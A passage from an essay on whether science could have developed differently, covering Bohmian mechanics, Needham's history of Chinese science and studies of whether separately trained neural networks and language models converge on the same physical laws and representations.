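Radick asks a similar question about genetics. The English biologist W. F. R. Weldon argued against Mendel's followers that peas come in many shades, not just yellow and green, and that an inherited factor can have different effects in different circumstances. He died in 1906 with his book on heredity unfinished. Radick and Annie Jamieson taught university students an introductory course along Weldon's lines. By the end, these students believed less strongly that genes determine people's traits, while students on a conventional course had hardly changed their minds. A biology based on Weldon's ideas would have had a different emphasis, and perhaps different effects on society, but it is hard to see how biologists could have failed to discover DNA.

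Some contingentists make a weaker claim. Kinzel points out that the historian Peter Bowler, who thinks biology would have developed very differently if Darwin had not written the *Origin of Species*, doesn't claim that this alternative biology would have been as successful as ours.

### Bohmian mechanics

Quantum mechanics supplies a rival that already exists. In the standard version, an electron generally has no definite position until someone measures it. Its wave function, ψ, gives only the probability |ψ|² of finding it in each place. Louis de Broglie presented a different theory in 1927, and David Bohm rediscovered and extended it in 1952. In Bohmian mechanics, the electron always has a position and the wave guides it. Its velocity is

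v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where m is the electron's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which the wave changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part.

An electron in empty space might have a wave shaped like a bell curve one nanometre wide. The wave spreads, and after about 17 femtoseconds (17 millionths of a billionth of a second) it is 1.4 times as wide. According to Bohm, an electron that started 1 nanometre from the centre is now 1.4 nanometres away, and one that started at 0.5 is at 0.7. Every possible position's distance from the centre grows by the same factor as the wave's width. If the starting positions followed |ψ|², the later ones do too, and waves of any other shape also preserve this match. So both theories predict the same pattern of results, although Bohm's electrons follow fixed laws and chance is basic to the standard theory.

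James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, argued in 1994 that the standard theory of quantum mechanics won because it came first. Loewer (1998) reviews the argument in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*. De Broglie gave up his theory after Wolfgang Pauli criticised it. Cushing imagines a history in which de Broglie answers Pauli, and someone proves in the 1920s what John Bell proved in 1964. Bell's theorem implies that particles far apart must affect one another in ways that no local theory allows. Critics held this non-locality against Bohm, but the standard theory has it too. In this alternative history, physicists who had grown up with definite particle paths would have had little reason to give them up. Cairns (2021), in *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*, calls quantum mechanics a seminal case for the debate because both theories have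 remained viable for so long.

The predictions of Bohm's theory and the standard theory are not quite identical. They differ because in the standard theory a measurement makes the wave collapse to a single result, while in Bohm's it never collapses. After a measurement, the two theories therefore describe the object and the measuring device, taken together, by different waves. Some further measurement on the pair could in principle tell the theories apart, but in practice nobody can carry it out. Cushing thought Bohm's theory might also make an extra prediction, about how long a particle spends inside a barrier. Loewer replies that the theory does give such a time, but that any actual measurement would come out the same under both theories.

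A bigger problem is that the theories may not be equally successful. Cushing and Loewer both set relativity aside. Bohm's particles respond instantly to distant ones, which seems to require a single "now" for the whole universe, and relativity has none. Physicists have built Bohmian versions of parts of particle physics, but those who predicted antimatter and calculated the electron's magnetism did not use particle paths. Cushing's supporters can fairly reply that very few people have ever worked on Bohm's theory.

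Physicists in Cushing's alternative history might also have found the standard theory. Squires, in *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, asks how long they would have taken to notice that they could predict every experiment without calculating the paths. They would then have had both theories and argued about whether the paths were real, roughly as physicists do now.

Cushing's example therefore makes it plausible that textbooks could have described a different world, one in which electrons have paths and nothing happens by chance, but it gives no reason to expect different experimental results. There may also be grounds for choosing between the ontologies, because theories can be better or worse in ways other than their predictions. Loewer thinks Bohm's theory is easily better than the vague standard account, but adds that it has other competitors, including the many-worlds interpretation.

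### The demand for a rival

Elsewhere, contingentists have no finished rival science to offer. Hacking remarked that inevitabilists are inclined to tell them to "put up or shut up", meaning to produce a successful alternative science or drop the claim.

Contingentists reply that no one person could meet this demand. Thousands of people worked for generations on the physics we have, with laboratories and with students to continue their work. The losing side in a scientific dispute usually loses its laboratories and students. The existing data may also favour the winners, because they decided what to measure. Aylward objects that the demand treats inevitabilism as true until someone refutes it. Heproposes asking whether each field or theory was inevitable separately, since the answer need not be the same for genes as for electrons.

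This explains why rivals are scarce, but doesn't show that they would have succeeded. Because so little effort has gone into developing them, their absence is weak evidence for either side. Inevitabilists, for their part, cannot point to a second mature science that developed separately and agreed with ours. They can also explain away a disagreement by saying it will end eventually, just as contingentists can explain away an agreement by attributing it to shared background. Kinzel thinks no amount of historical evidence need force either side to give in.

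### When the route changes the content

A small difference might grow because, as Feynman pointed out, equivalent formulations of a theory suggest different next theories. Newton's mechanics, for example, can be formulated using forces, using energy written in terms of a particle's position and momentum, or by giving every possible path a number, called the action, that is used to pick out the path the particle takes.

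The energy and action versions of classical mechanics were better starting points for quantum mechanics than the version with forces. In 1925 Paul Dirac noticed that an expression in the energy version, {q, p} = 1, closely resembled the new quantum rule qp − pq = iħ, and this gave him a general method for turning classical equations into quantum ones. Feynman started from the action and developed a version of quantum mechanics in which every possible path contributes an amount e^(iS/ħ). Someone who knew only the version with forces would have found either step much harder. In this case, though, both routes led to the same predictions.

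Bohm's theory has also led to new questions. Loewer notes that it prompted Bell to ask whether every theory with the quantum predictions must be non-local. Physicists of every persuasion now draw on the resulting theorem and the experiments it inspired. In the 1990s Antony Valentini suggested that particle positions in the early universe might not have followed |ψ|². If so, some particles could still break the usual quantum rules, and people might even use them to send signals faster than light. The idea makes no sense in the standard theory, which has no such positions. Nobody has found evidence for it, but if someone did, the two theories would differ in their predictions as well as their ontology.

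The way a community reaches a theory can therefore affect what the theory says, but if the theory makes a new prediction, both sides can test it. If they share their results, the disagreement should last only until someone can do the experiment. This fits the Soviet disputes about the early universe, where tests were hard to find. There is less reason to expect agreement when differences never lead to a test, and a community may never ask a question that its own picture of the world doesn't suggest.

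### Physics matured only once

Weinberg also argued that scientists of every nation, race and gender understand the laws of physics in the same way. He considered the objection that this merely reflects Western influence or entrenched authority, but found it unconvincing because authority has very little influence in physics. Heisenberg and de Broglie, for example, tried late in life to move physics in their own directions, without lasting success.

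Scientists can influence one another's conclusions without anyone giving orders. Physics students in Seoul and São Paulo learn from similar textbooks and repeat the same classic experiments. Their widespread agreement is good evidence that the results are reliable, but we can infer little from it about which theories a separate scientific tradition would have reached.

A simple calculation shows how little one case can settle. Suppose someone has no idea how likely a separate mature science is to agree with ours, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k separate sciences have all agreed with ours, the chance that the next one will agree is

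(k + 1)/(k + 2).

One such science would raise the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten would raise it to 11/12. Our own physics doesn't count because it was bound to agree with itself, so k, the number of such sciences, is still zero. Seki's numbers and Madhava's series are evidence about particular results, but neither came from a separate mature physics.

### Needham's rivers

Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became a leading historian of Chinese science, spent decades asking why modern science arose in Europe and not in China, which he believed had been ahead for much of the Middle Ages. His question assumes that there was only one modern science to reach. In *Speech for the Opening Meeting of the Fifteenth International Congress*, Needham (1978) defended this assumption against Oswald Spengler, a German writer who thought each civilisation's science was like a work of art, valid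 only in its own time and place. Needham replied that people have always lived in an environment with much the same properties, so true knowledge of it will tend towards the same structure.

Needham compared the older traditions to rivers that flow into the sea of modern science. In 1966 he estimated that European mathematics, astronomy and physics had overtaken the Chinese versions by about 1610, and that by 1644 the two had fused so completely that nobody could tell them apart. By his estimate, botany fused only in about 1880. In medicine, judging by how patients fared, he thought Europe did not pull ahead until about 1900, and the two traditions had still not fused when he wrote. He proposed a general law that fusion takes longer the more a science deals with living things.

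Nathan Sivin, who worked with Needham but disagreed with him on much of this, pointed out that the Jesuits had taught Tycho's astronomy and held back Copernicus's, so China could hardly have joined modern astronomy by 1644. He also disliked the question of why China had no scientific revolution, which he compared to asking why your name isn't on page 3 of today's newspaper. He argued that, by the usual standards, China did have a scientific revolution in the seventeenth century, when its astronomers took up geometry and trigonometry and changed their minds about what counts as an explanation. But they used the new methods to revive and improve ancient Chinese astronomy, and no wider upheaval followed.

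"Replacement" may also be a better word than "fusion" for what happened. Astronomers still use Chinese observations, such as the record of a new star in 1054 that dates the explosion behind the Crab Nebula, but they don't use the methods of the Shoushi li. In 1872 the Japanese government ordered schools to teach Western mathematics, and Seki's tradition died out. If Chinese astronomers had arrived at elliptical orbits on their own, that would have been strong evidence for inevitabilism, but their adoption of a theory that already worked is much weaker evidence.

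Needham was less sure that every successful science must reach the same theories than his river metaphor suggests. In his speech, he called modern science provisional and said that future physics and biology might have to treat nature more like an organism. If so, he thought, traditional Chinese thought could still contribute to them.

### The medicine that did not fuse

Chinese medicine has kept its own theory through more than a century of close contact with Western medicine. Its practitioners explain illness by the flow of *qi*, a vital force, and acupuncturists place needles along meridians, the channels that are supposed to carry it. Needham hoped that laboratory research would explain acupuncture and bring the two traditions together. Researchers looked for the meridians in body tissue and electrical measurements but never established that they exist. Many doctors in China now switch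 between the two systems without combining them.

Chinese medical theory has not matched the success of its rival, so their lasting disagreement is not the example contingentists need. A German trial published in 2007 gave 1,162 people with chronic back pain one of three treatments. Six months later, 47.6 per cent of those given traditional acupuncture had clearly improved, compared with 44.2 per cent of those given shallower needling at the wrong points and 27.4 per cent of those given drugs and exercise. Needling, or the attention that comes with it, seems to help, but placing the needles according to the theory made little difference.

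Some Chinese remedies have worked very well without the theory behind them. In about 1971 the chemist Tu Youyou was searching old medical books for a malaria treatment and found a fourth-century recipe for soaking sweet wormwood in water and wringing out the juice. The recipe made her suspect that heat destroyed the active ingredient, so she extracted it at a low temperature. The drug, artemisinin, has since saved millions of lives, and doctors prescribe it without reference to qi.

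Needham thought Chinese and Western medicine were slow to merge because living things are so complicated. The difficulty of testing medical theories may matter as much. Astronomers can check an eclipse forecast within hours, but patients often recover whatever a doctor does, so a mistaken theory can survive for centuries. Chinese medicine also had state support after Mao Zedong called it a "treasure house" in 1958.

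### The forms that survive

Inevitabilism is best supported for predictions that people can test precisely. Groups that study the same thing, measure it equally well and compare results will probably eventually agree on the numbers, and contingentists have no lasting counterexample from a mature science. Inevitabilism is much less secure for claims about what exists, as Fresnel's ether and Bohm's particles show.

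Contingentism is convincing about the order of discoveries, the questions people ask and the formulations they use. It is plausible about ontology, and about content where tests are weak or far off. No example supports the boldest version, in which an equally successful physics would make different predictions about the same experiments.

Trizio distinguishes two forms of inevitabilism. In the weak form, people with our minds and our scientific starting point could not have reached an equally successful alternative to our science. In the strong form, no such alternative is possible for anyone. Human history is mainly evidence about the weak form. Even if every human tradition had independently reached the same physics, a reasoner with a different kind of mind might still succeed with a different one.

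## Do separately trained neural networks settle on the same theory?

There is only one mature physics, but researchers can train hundreds of neural networks on the same data and compare what they learn. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the formula's predictions fit the data. Two networks trained separately exchange no information, but the independence problem remains in another form because the same people often choose the data, design and training method for both.

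Two networks can make the same predictions and still differ internally. They may have different representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode their inputs, and so treat different things as alike. They may also follow different laws, a difference that shows up when they face a new kind of problem. Training usually rewards only good predictions, so agreement in representations or laws is better evidence for inevitabilism than agreement in predictions.

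### Energy or action

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) let networks choose between the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations of mechanics. The Hamiltonian is the sum, T + V, of an object's kinetic energy T, which comes from its motion, and its potential energy V, which usually depends on its position. The Lagrangian is the difference, T − V.

The simplest example is a weight on a spring. If x is its position and y its velocity, then in suitable units T = ½y², V = ½x² and the acceleration is −x. Let S be either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian, and write S_x for the rate at which S changes with x. The two rules for the acceleration are

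Hamiltonian: −S_x
Lagrangian: (S_x − S_xy y) / S_yy.

With S = ½y² + ½x², the Hamiltonian rule gives −x. The Lagrangian rule also gives −x with S = ½y² − ½x², because S_x is −x, S_xy is 0 and S_yy is 1.

Each network had to learn a function S for each system and a single rule for turning S into an acceleration in all of them. The rule was a weighted sum of terms. Fu and colleagues built each term by multiplying x, y, S_x or S_y by zero, one or two factors. The six possible factors were the three second derivatives of S and their inverses, so the sum had 4 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 × 4 = 172 terms.

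The main experiment used 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Training began with the spring and added another system every 10,000 steps: a pendulum, an object moving under gravity, a spring whose mass moves at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems.

Some networks succeeded on the spring but failed on the pendulum or on gravity. Others failed early but recovered when trained on harder systems. On the spring alone, one network used 42 terms, but many were just multiples of one another because its S was roughly quadratic, which made the second derivatives nearly constant. Harder systems removed much of the freedom to use such interchangeable terms. In another network, the number of important terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as training added the other systems.

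On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned a Hamiltonian. From gravity onwards, they shifted to a Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues then tested how well they could rebuild each rule from the terms a network was using, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
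| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

They conclude that two AI scientists agree, with some caveats, and that no third description of mechanics seems to exist within their 172 terms.

### What the networks could have found

The researchers' choices explain much of this result. Every network had to start from a single function S, an idea that physicists did not develop until about a century after Newton. The list of terms also contained both textbook rules, so each network had to select a law rather than invent one.

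The coordinates favoured the Lagrangian too. The energy of the fast-moving weight is 1/√(1 − y²) + ½x², where y is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Putting this into the Hamiltonian rule gives an acceleration of −x, but the correct value is −x(1 − y²)^(3/2), which is −0.65x at half the speed of light. The Hamiltonian works if the weight is described by its momentum, but the networks received its velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an accurate Hamiltonian and makes the shift unsurprising. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the networks had already shifted when gravity was added to the list, and there velocity and momentum are the same, so both descriptions work.

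The test for distinguishing the two descriptions was also crude. Fu and colleagues fitted each S to c₁T + c₂V and labelled it a Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and a Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. An S that resembled neither still got one of these labels, and many of the learned functions seem to have been close to the boundary between the two.

Their evidence for agreement has a similar weakness. They compared 50 networks by finding the pattern that explained most of the variation in each network's terms. These patterns matched closely across networks. But for the simpler systems, the pattern was mostly the true acceleration, so the match shows little more than that all the networks predicted the motion correctly.

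Training order also mattered. Networks trained on the harder systems first relied more on S_x and y, while those that started with the spring kept many terms containing x. This is a small example of training order affecting how a theory is formulated, among learners with the same design and data.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network no list of possible laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its task was to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

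They then gave the same network some further training to predict the force on a planet. If it had been using Newton's law all along, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces were poor even for our own solar system. To find out what law it was following, they ran a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

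F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where r is the distance and m₁ one of the masses. Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

The five formulas are better evidence that the network had no general law of gravity than that it had found five strange ones. The search program has to return a formula, and it will return an odd one if the forces follow no simple law.

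The network may have learned only what its task required. Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence of this in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Similarly, Chinese astronomers missed the Moon's evection because their work did not require it.

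### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Vafa and colleagues showed that their network's bias was not towards Newton's mechanics. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that small changes to the design can produce a bias towards Newton's mechanics.

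They first looked at how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, on which the points of a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

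Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates. They also added small errors to the positions during training, so the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions improved, but it still did not settle on Newton's force.

What made the difference was how much of the past the network could see. If a planet's last two positions are r₀ and r₁, and the time between observations is a short interval Δt, its next position is approximately

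r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity produces. Newton's method therefore needs only two positions. The other method is to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler's laws suggest. At every point of an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the planet's distance from the Sun is p − Ax − By, where p, A and B are constants. Three exact positions are enough to find the constants, and further positions help to average out errors.

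The table gives the R² for reading each quantity off the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With the same kind of data and almost the same design, one network's representation contained Newton's force and the other's contained Kepler's ellipse. The Kepler network also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not have produced the Newtonian representation. People had to limit how much past data the network could use, and they did so because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

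Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem. In their simulations every star pulled equally hard, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had used stars with between half and five times the Sun's mass. A network can therefore pass Liu and colleagues' test without having a law that works for stars of other masses. Reading the force off a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training, which was the great advantage of Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses.

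### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test a network for a law only if they already know the law, but they can compare two representations without knowing what a correct one would look like.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, because pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world.

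Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence: a network that does many tasks has to capture more about the world, a larger network is more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They connected the hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. The hypothesis is also close to the idea of natural abstractions, which holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same concepts.

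One way to measure the similarity between a vision network and a language network is to compare neighbours across 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, then the ten captions that the language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many of the ten match. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours (10/1,023).

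Another measure, CKA, uses all the pairwise similarities at once. Two people's maps of the world might both put Belgium next to the Netherlands and Peru next to Bolivia, but put very different distances between Europe and South America. The maps would agree well about neighbours but less well about overall layout, and CKA is closer to a measure of overall layout.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of networks can inflate their similarity scores. If two networks represented each of n items with d independent random numbers, their expected CKA score would be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items and 1,024 numbers per item, that is 0.5. Real networks are far from random, but their scores are also inflated to some extent. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best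 match, which gives deep networks more chances to match by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only similarity that exceeded the scores from 95 per cent of the shuffles. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with the ability of the language network. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose steadily with size. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

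Capable networks therefore increasingly represent the same things as most alike, but there is little evidence that they converge on the same overall layout. Even the distances between close neighbours differ across networks. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

### Eleven kinds of network look at galaxies

People choose what to photograph and how to caption it. Galaxies make a better test because astronomers can measure their physical properties independently. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven families of networks, only two of which had trained mainly on astronomical data. Most of the others had trained on everyday pictures, some of them with text.

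They first tried to read three properties of each galaxy from a network's activity: its redshift (a guide to its distance), its mass in stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to its mass. Larger networks generally did better. Networks that did better were also more alike in which galaxies they placed close together. The rank correlation was about 0.7 within a family of networks and about 0.45 across families. The overall layout showed no clear trend.

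The most interesting comparison was between networks that processed pictures of galaxies and a specialised network that processed the galaxies' spectra (their brightness at each wavelength) and had never processed a picture. The better a picture network was at the physics, the more closely it matched the spectrum network in which galaxies it represented as similar. Pictures and spectra have almost nothing in common except the galaxies, so this is good evidence that something about the galaxies themselves produces part of the agreement.

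The DINOv3 family was an exception. Its smaller networks had learned by imitating a much larger one. As these "students" increased in size, they became more like their teacher and less like the other families, although they were as good at the physics or better. So a network can improve without becoming more like the others. This is a little like the effect of a strong scientific school, such as Landau's.

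The overall result is also weaker with DINOv3 included. Borrell and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours rose with network size in 60 of 96 checks, or 62 per cent, when chance would give half. It rose in 51 of the 69 checks without DINOv3, but in only 9 of the 27 within that family. They then left DINOv3 out of their remaining comparisons of representations, so the correlations above come from networks that were already more likely to support the hypothesis.

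### Why would representations agree?

Two networks can both predict accurately and still have different representations. Suppose one network's first layer passes on two numbers and its second layer adds them. Another network's first layer multiplies one of the numbers by ten, and its second layer divides that number by ten before adding. Both networks give the same answers, but items whose first-layer outputs are close together in one network may be far apart in the other.

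Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied networks that only multiply and add, without the extra steps that let ordinary networks learn curves. They show that the networks' representations don't match in almost all of the best-fitting solutions, but that the usual training method finds the solutions where they do.

That method, called stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. The adjustments are noisy, and over time the noise moves the networks toward solutions in which individual examples change the weights least. For these simple networks, essentially one representation meets that condition, apart from rotations and changes of scale. Two networks will share it even if they differ in size and receive the same data in different forms.

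None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed explains the agreement in this case. The solutions are all equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain why the networks share one of them. Shared assumptions can also explain agreement among people, as with Copernicus and the Islamic astronomers.

Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the perfect match. One is weight decay, a common technique that keeps the weights small. Another is changing the form of the answers one network must give, although changing the form of its inputs does not break the match. They put the similarity of real networks at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

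Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give the world a larger role in their explanation. They propose that a network represents each thing by a small set of attributes. A cat might have fur, whiskers and four legs, and it shares most of these with a tiger, so any good network would place cats near tigers. But networks weight the attributes differently, so the larger distances need not match. This would explain why nearest neighbours match across networks better than overall layouts do.

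If each network has to estimate the attributes from examples, networks should agree more about things that appear more often in the training examples. Bangachev and colleagues confirmed this with English words. Disagreement between networks fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error would.

A network's design still affects how similar it becomes to others. Li, Ma and colleagues trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it (*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, 2026). All the networks used the same design for prediction, but each received its images through a different, previously trained vision network. Those with a transformer for vision generally grew more alike, while the one with ResNet, an older design that scans an image through small windows,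 remained different from the others in all five environments.

ResNet usually led to worse planning as well, so an inevitabilist could dismiss most of these differences by appealing to Hacking's condition about success. The maze result is harder to dismiss, because the ResNet version succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and its representation was still the odd one out. This is only one simple task, but it suggests that a different way of processing images can lead to a different representation that works just as well.

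### From similar representations to laws

It is not obvious what a shared representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light. The pattern might mean "dog", with occasional mistakes, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse". Correlations alone can't settle which it means, so one also has to know how the rest of the system uses the pattern.

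Two networks could have the same pattern, and the question would still be open for both. Landau and Keren therefore think the evidence fits the more modest claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. It does not show that the networks are converging on reality. Their objection is weaker for the galaxies, where the shared structure matches properties that astronomers have measured, though astronomers had already named those properties.

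Agreeing on which things are alike is also much weaker than agreeing on laws. Zel'dovich and Peebles disagreed about whether galaxies or giant sheets of matter formed first, but they could have sorted the same photographs of galaxies into the same groups.

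## Is a language model a separate scientific tradition?

The networks that learned planetary motion from lists of positions began with no physics, but a language model has learned nearly all of it before anyone asks about a planet. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions of pages that people wrote. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p bits, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Suppose a page contains the words "inversely proportional to the square of the", followed by "distance". A model that gives "distance" a probability of 1/4 has a penalty of 2 bits, and one that gives it 15/16 has a penalty of about 0.09 bits. Training therefore builds in Newton's law of gravitation, along with the ideas of force and distance.

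This makes a language model a poor candidate for a separate tradition, even if it is very unlike a brain. Seki could not have read Bernoulli's book, but an ordinary language model has trained on accounts of both men's work. Its questions, notation and ontology come from people, as do its judgments about which theories failed. Later training on problems with checkable answers can take it beyond the texts it trained on, but that training starts from what it learned from them.

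### Prompts in Chinese and English

Human writing varies, so a model might contain several traditions and switch between them. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested this with questionnaires from cultural psychology. They found that OpenAI's GPT gave more holistic answers in Chinese and more analytic ones in English, the contrast Nisbett studied in people. Baidu's ERNIE, a Chinese model, showed the same shift. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, the researchers collected 100 responses to each measure in each language, and the result held across prompt formats. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding.

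*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a model's country from the effect of the language of the task. Co-author Kaiping Peng had run the experiments on contradiction with Nisbett. The team gave American and Chinese models the same tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. The table shows whether the differences on six measures of thinking style matched those between Americans and East Asians.

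| Measure | Did American and Chinese models differ as people do? | Did English and Chinese prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in a drawn landscape | No | Yes |
| Height of the horizon in the drawing | No | No |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | Yes | No |
| Blaming an individual for a problem at work | No | Yes |
| Blaming the group | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing things by relationship, not category | No | No |

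The models' scene descriptions focused more on the surroundings when the prompts were in English than when they were in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern. However, Hu and colleagues used only one language model and one image generator from each country. A hundred runs of one model lack the variety of a hundred people, so the comparison gives little idea of how Chinese and American models differ in general.

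Other tests are just as mixed. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on Masuda and Nisbett's experiment with underwater scenes, found that a model's size and output language both affected its cognitive style. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested words such as "this" and "that", which Chinese and English speakers interpret differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered similarly in both languages. In four conditions, it chose one kind of answer 64, 58, 40 and 38 per cent of the time in English, and 68, 62, 40 and 44 per cent in Chinese. This may be because a concept activates largely the same artificial neurons whichever language it appears in, according to research on models' internal activity that Hu and colleagues cite.

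The language of a prompt can change what a model emphasises, but prompting in Chinese does not give access to a Chinese science that developed apart from the English one, because the model uses the same weights for both languages.

### How many independent models are there?

Language models built by different companies might at least count as separate researchers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long phrases in common.

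Some of that similarity comes from the way researchers measured it. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that on about half the prompts, even answers with different ideas typically scored above 0.7, the threshold the earlier researchers had used. Two answers to the same question share its subject and much of its vocabulary, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. When the ideas are counted directly, the most common one accounts for 68 per cent of the answers about time, but only 23 per cent of those about nature.

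Models can also learn from one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models, including one that trained on another model's reasoning. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford argue in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that modern models are closely related because they all trained on the web, directly or through each other's output.

This matters for counting agreements. If every pair among n equally reliable sources has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth only

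n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With 70 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody has measured the right value of ρ for scientific ideas, but agreement among dozens of chatbots is clearly much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

### Rerunning history

A vintage model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date, so it inherits earlier science but not later work. If it reaches a later discovery by itself, it did not copy the answer.

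In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. This has become known as the Einstein test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Make an 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) reports that Hassabis regards it as a test of general intelligence.

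The choice of date matters a great deal. Einstein had realised by 1907 that acceleration imitates gravity. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space would see every dropped object hit the floor at the same time, just as on Earth. In 1911 he used this idea to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight. He found an angle of

2GM/(c²R),

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. That is about 0.87 seconds of arc with modern values. The finished theory gives twice as much, because space is curved as well. A model with all the physics of 1911 would therefore start with Einstein's central idea and half the right answer. It would still have to find the curvature and the equations.

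Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier date. His GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described observations to the model and asked for explanations. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light of frequency f delivers its energy in packets of size hf. If an electron needs an energy W to escape, it leaves with at most

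E = hf − W.

Violet light delivers about 3.1 electronvolts per packet, and releasing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3, so electrons come out with up to 0.8 electronvolts. Deep red light delivers only about 1.9 per packet, so it releases no electrons, however bright it is. GPT-1900 once generated the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is part of the right idea, but it did not develop this into a theory.

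Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Its answers included an account of gravity based on the light-carrying ether, which most physicists in 1900 still accepted. Most of its attempts failed, and Hla doubts that the model understood the physics even in the better ones, since a model can imitate the phrasing of old books without following their arguments. Picking out good answers adds to the doubt, because a lucky phrase that turned up in only 2 per cent of answers would have an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred.

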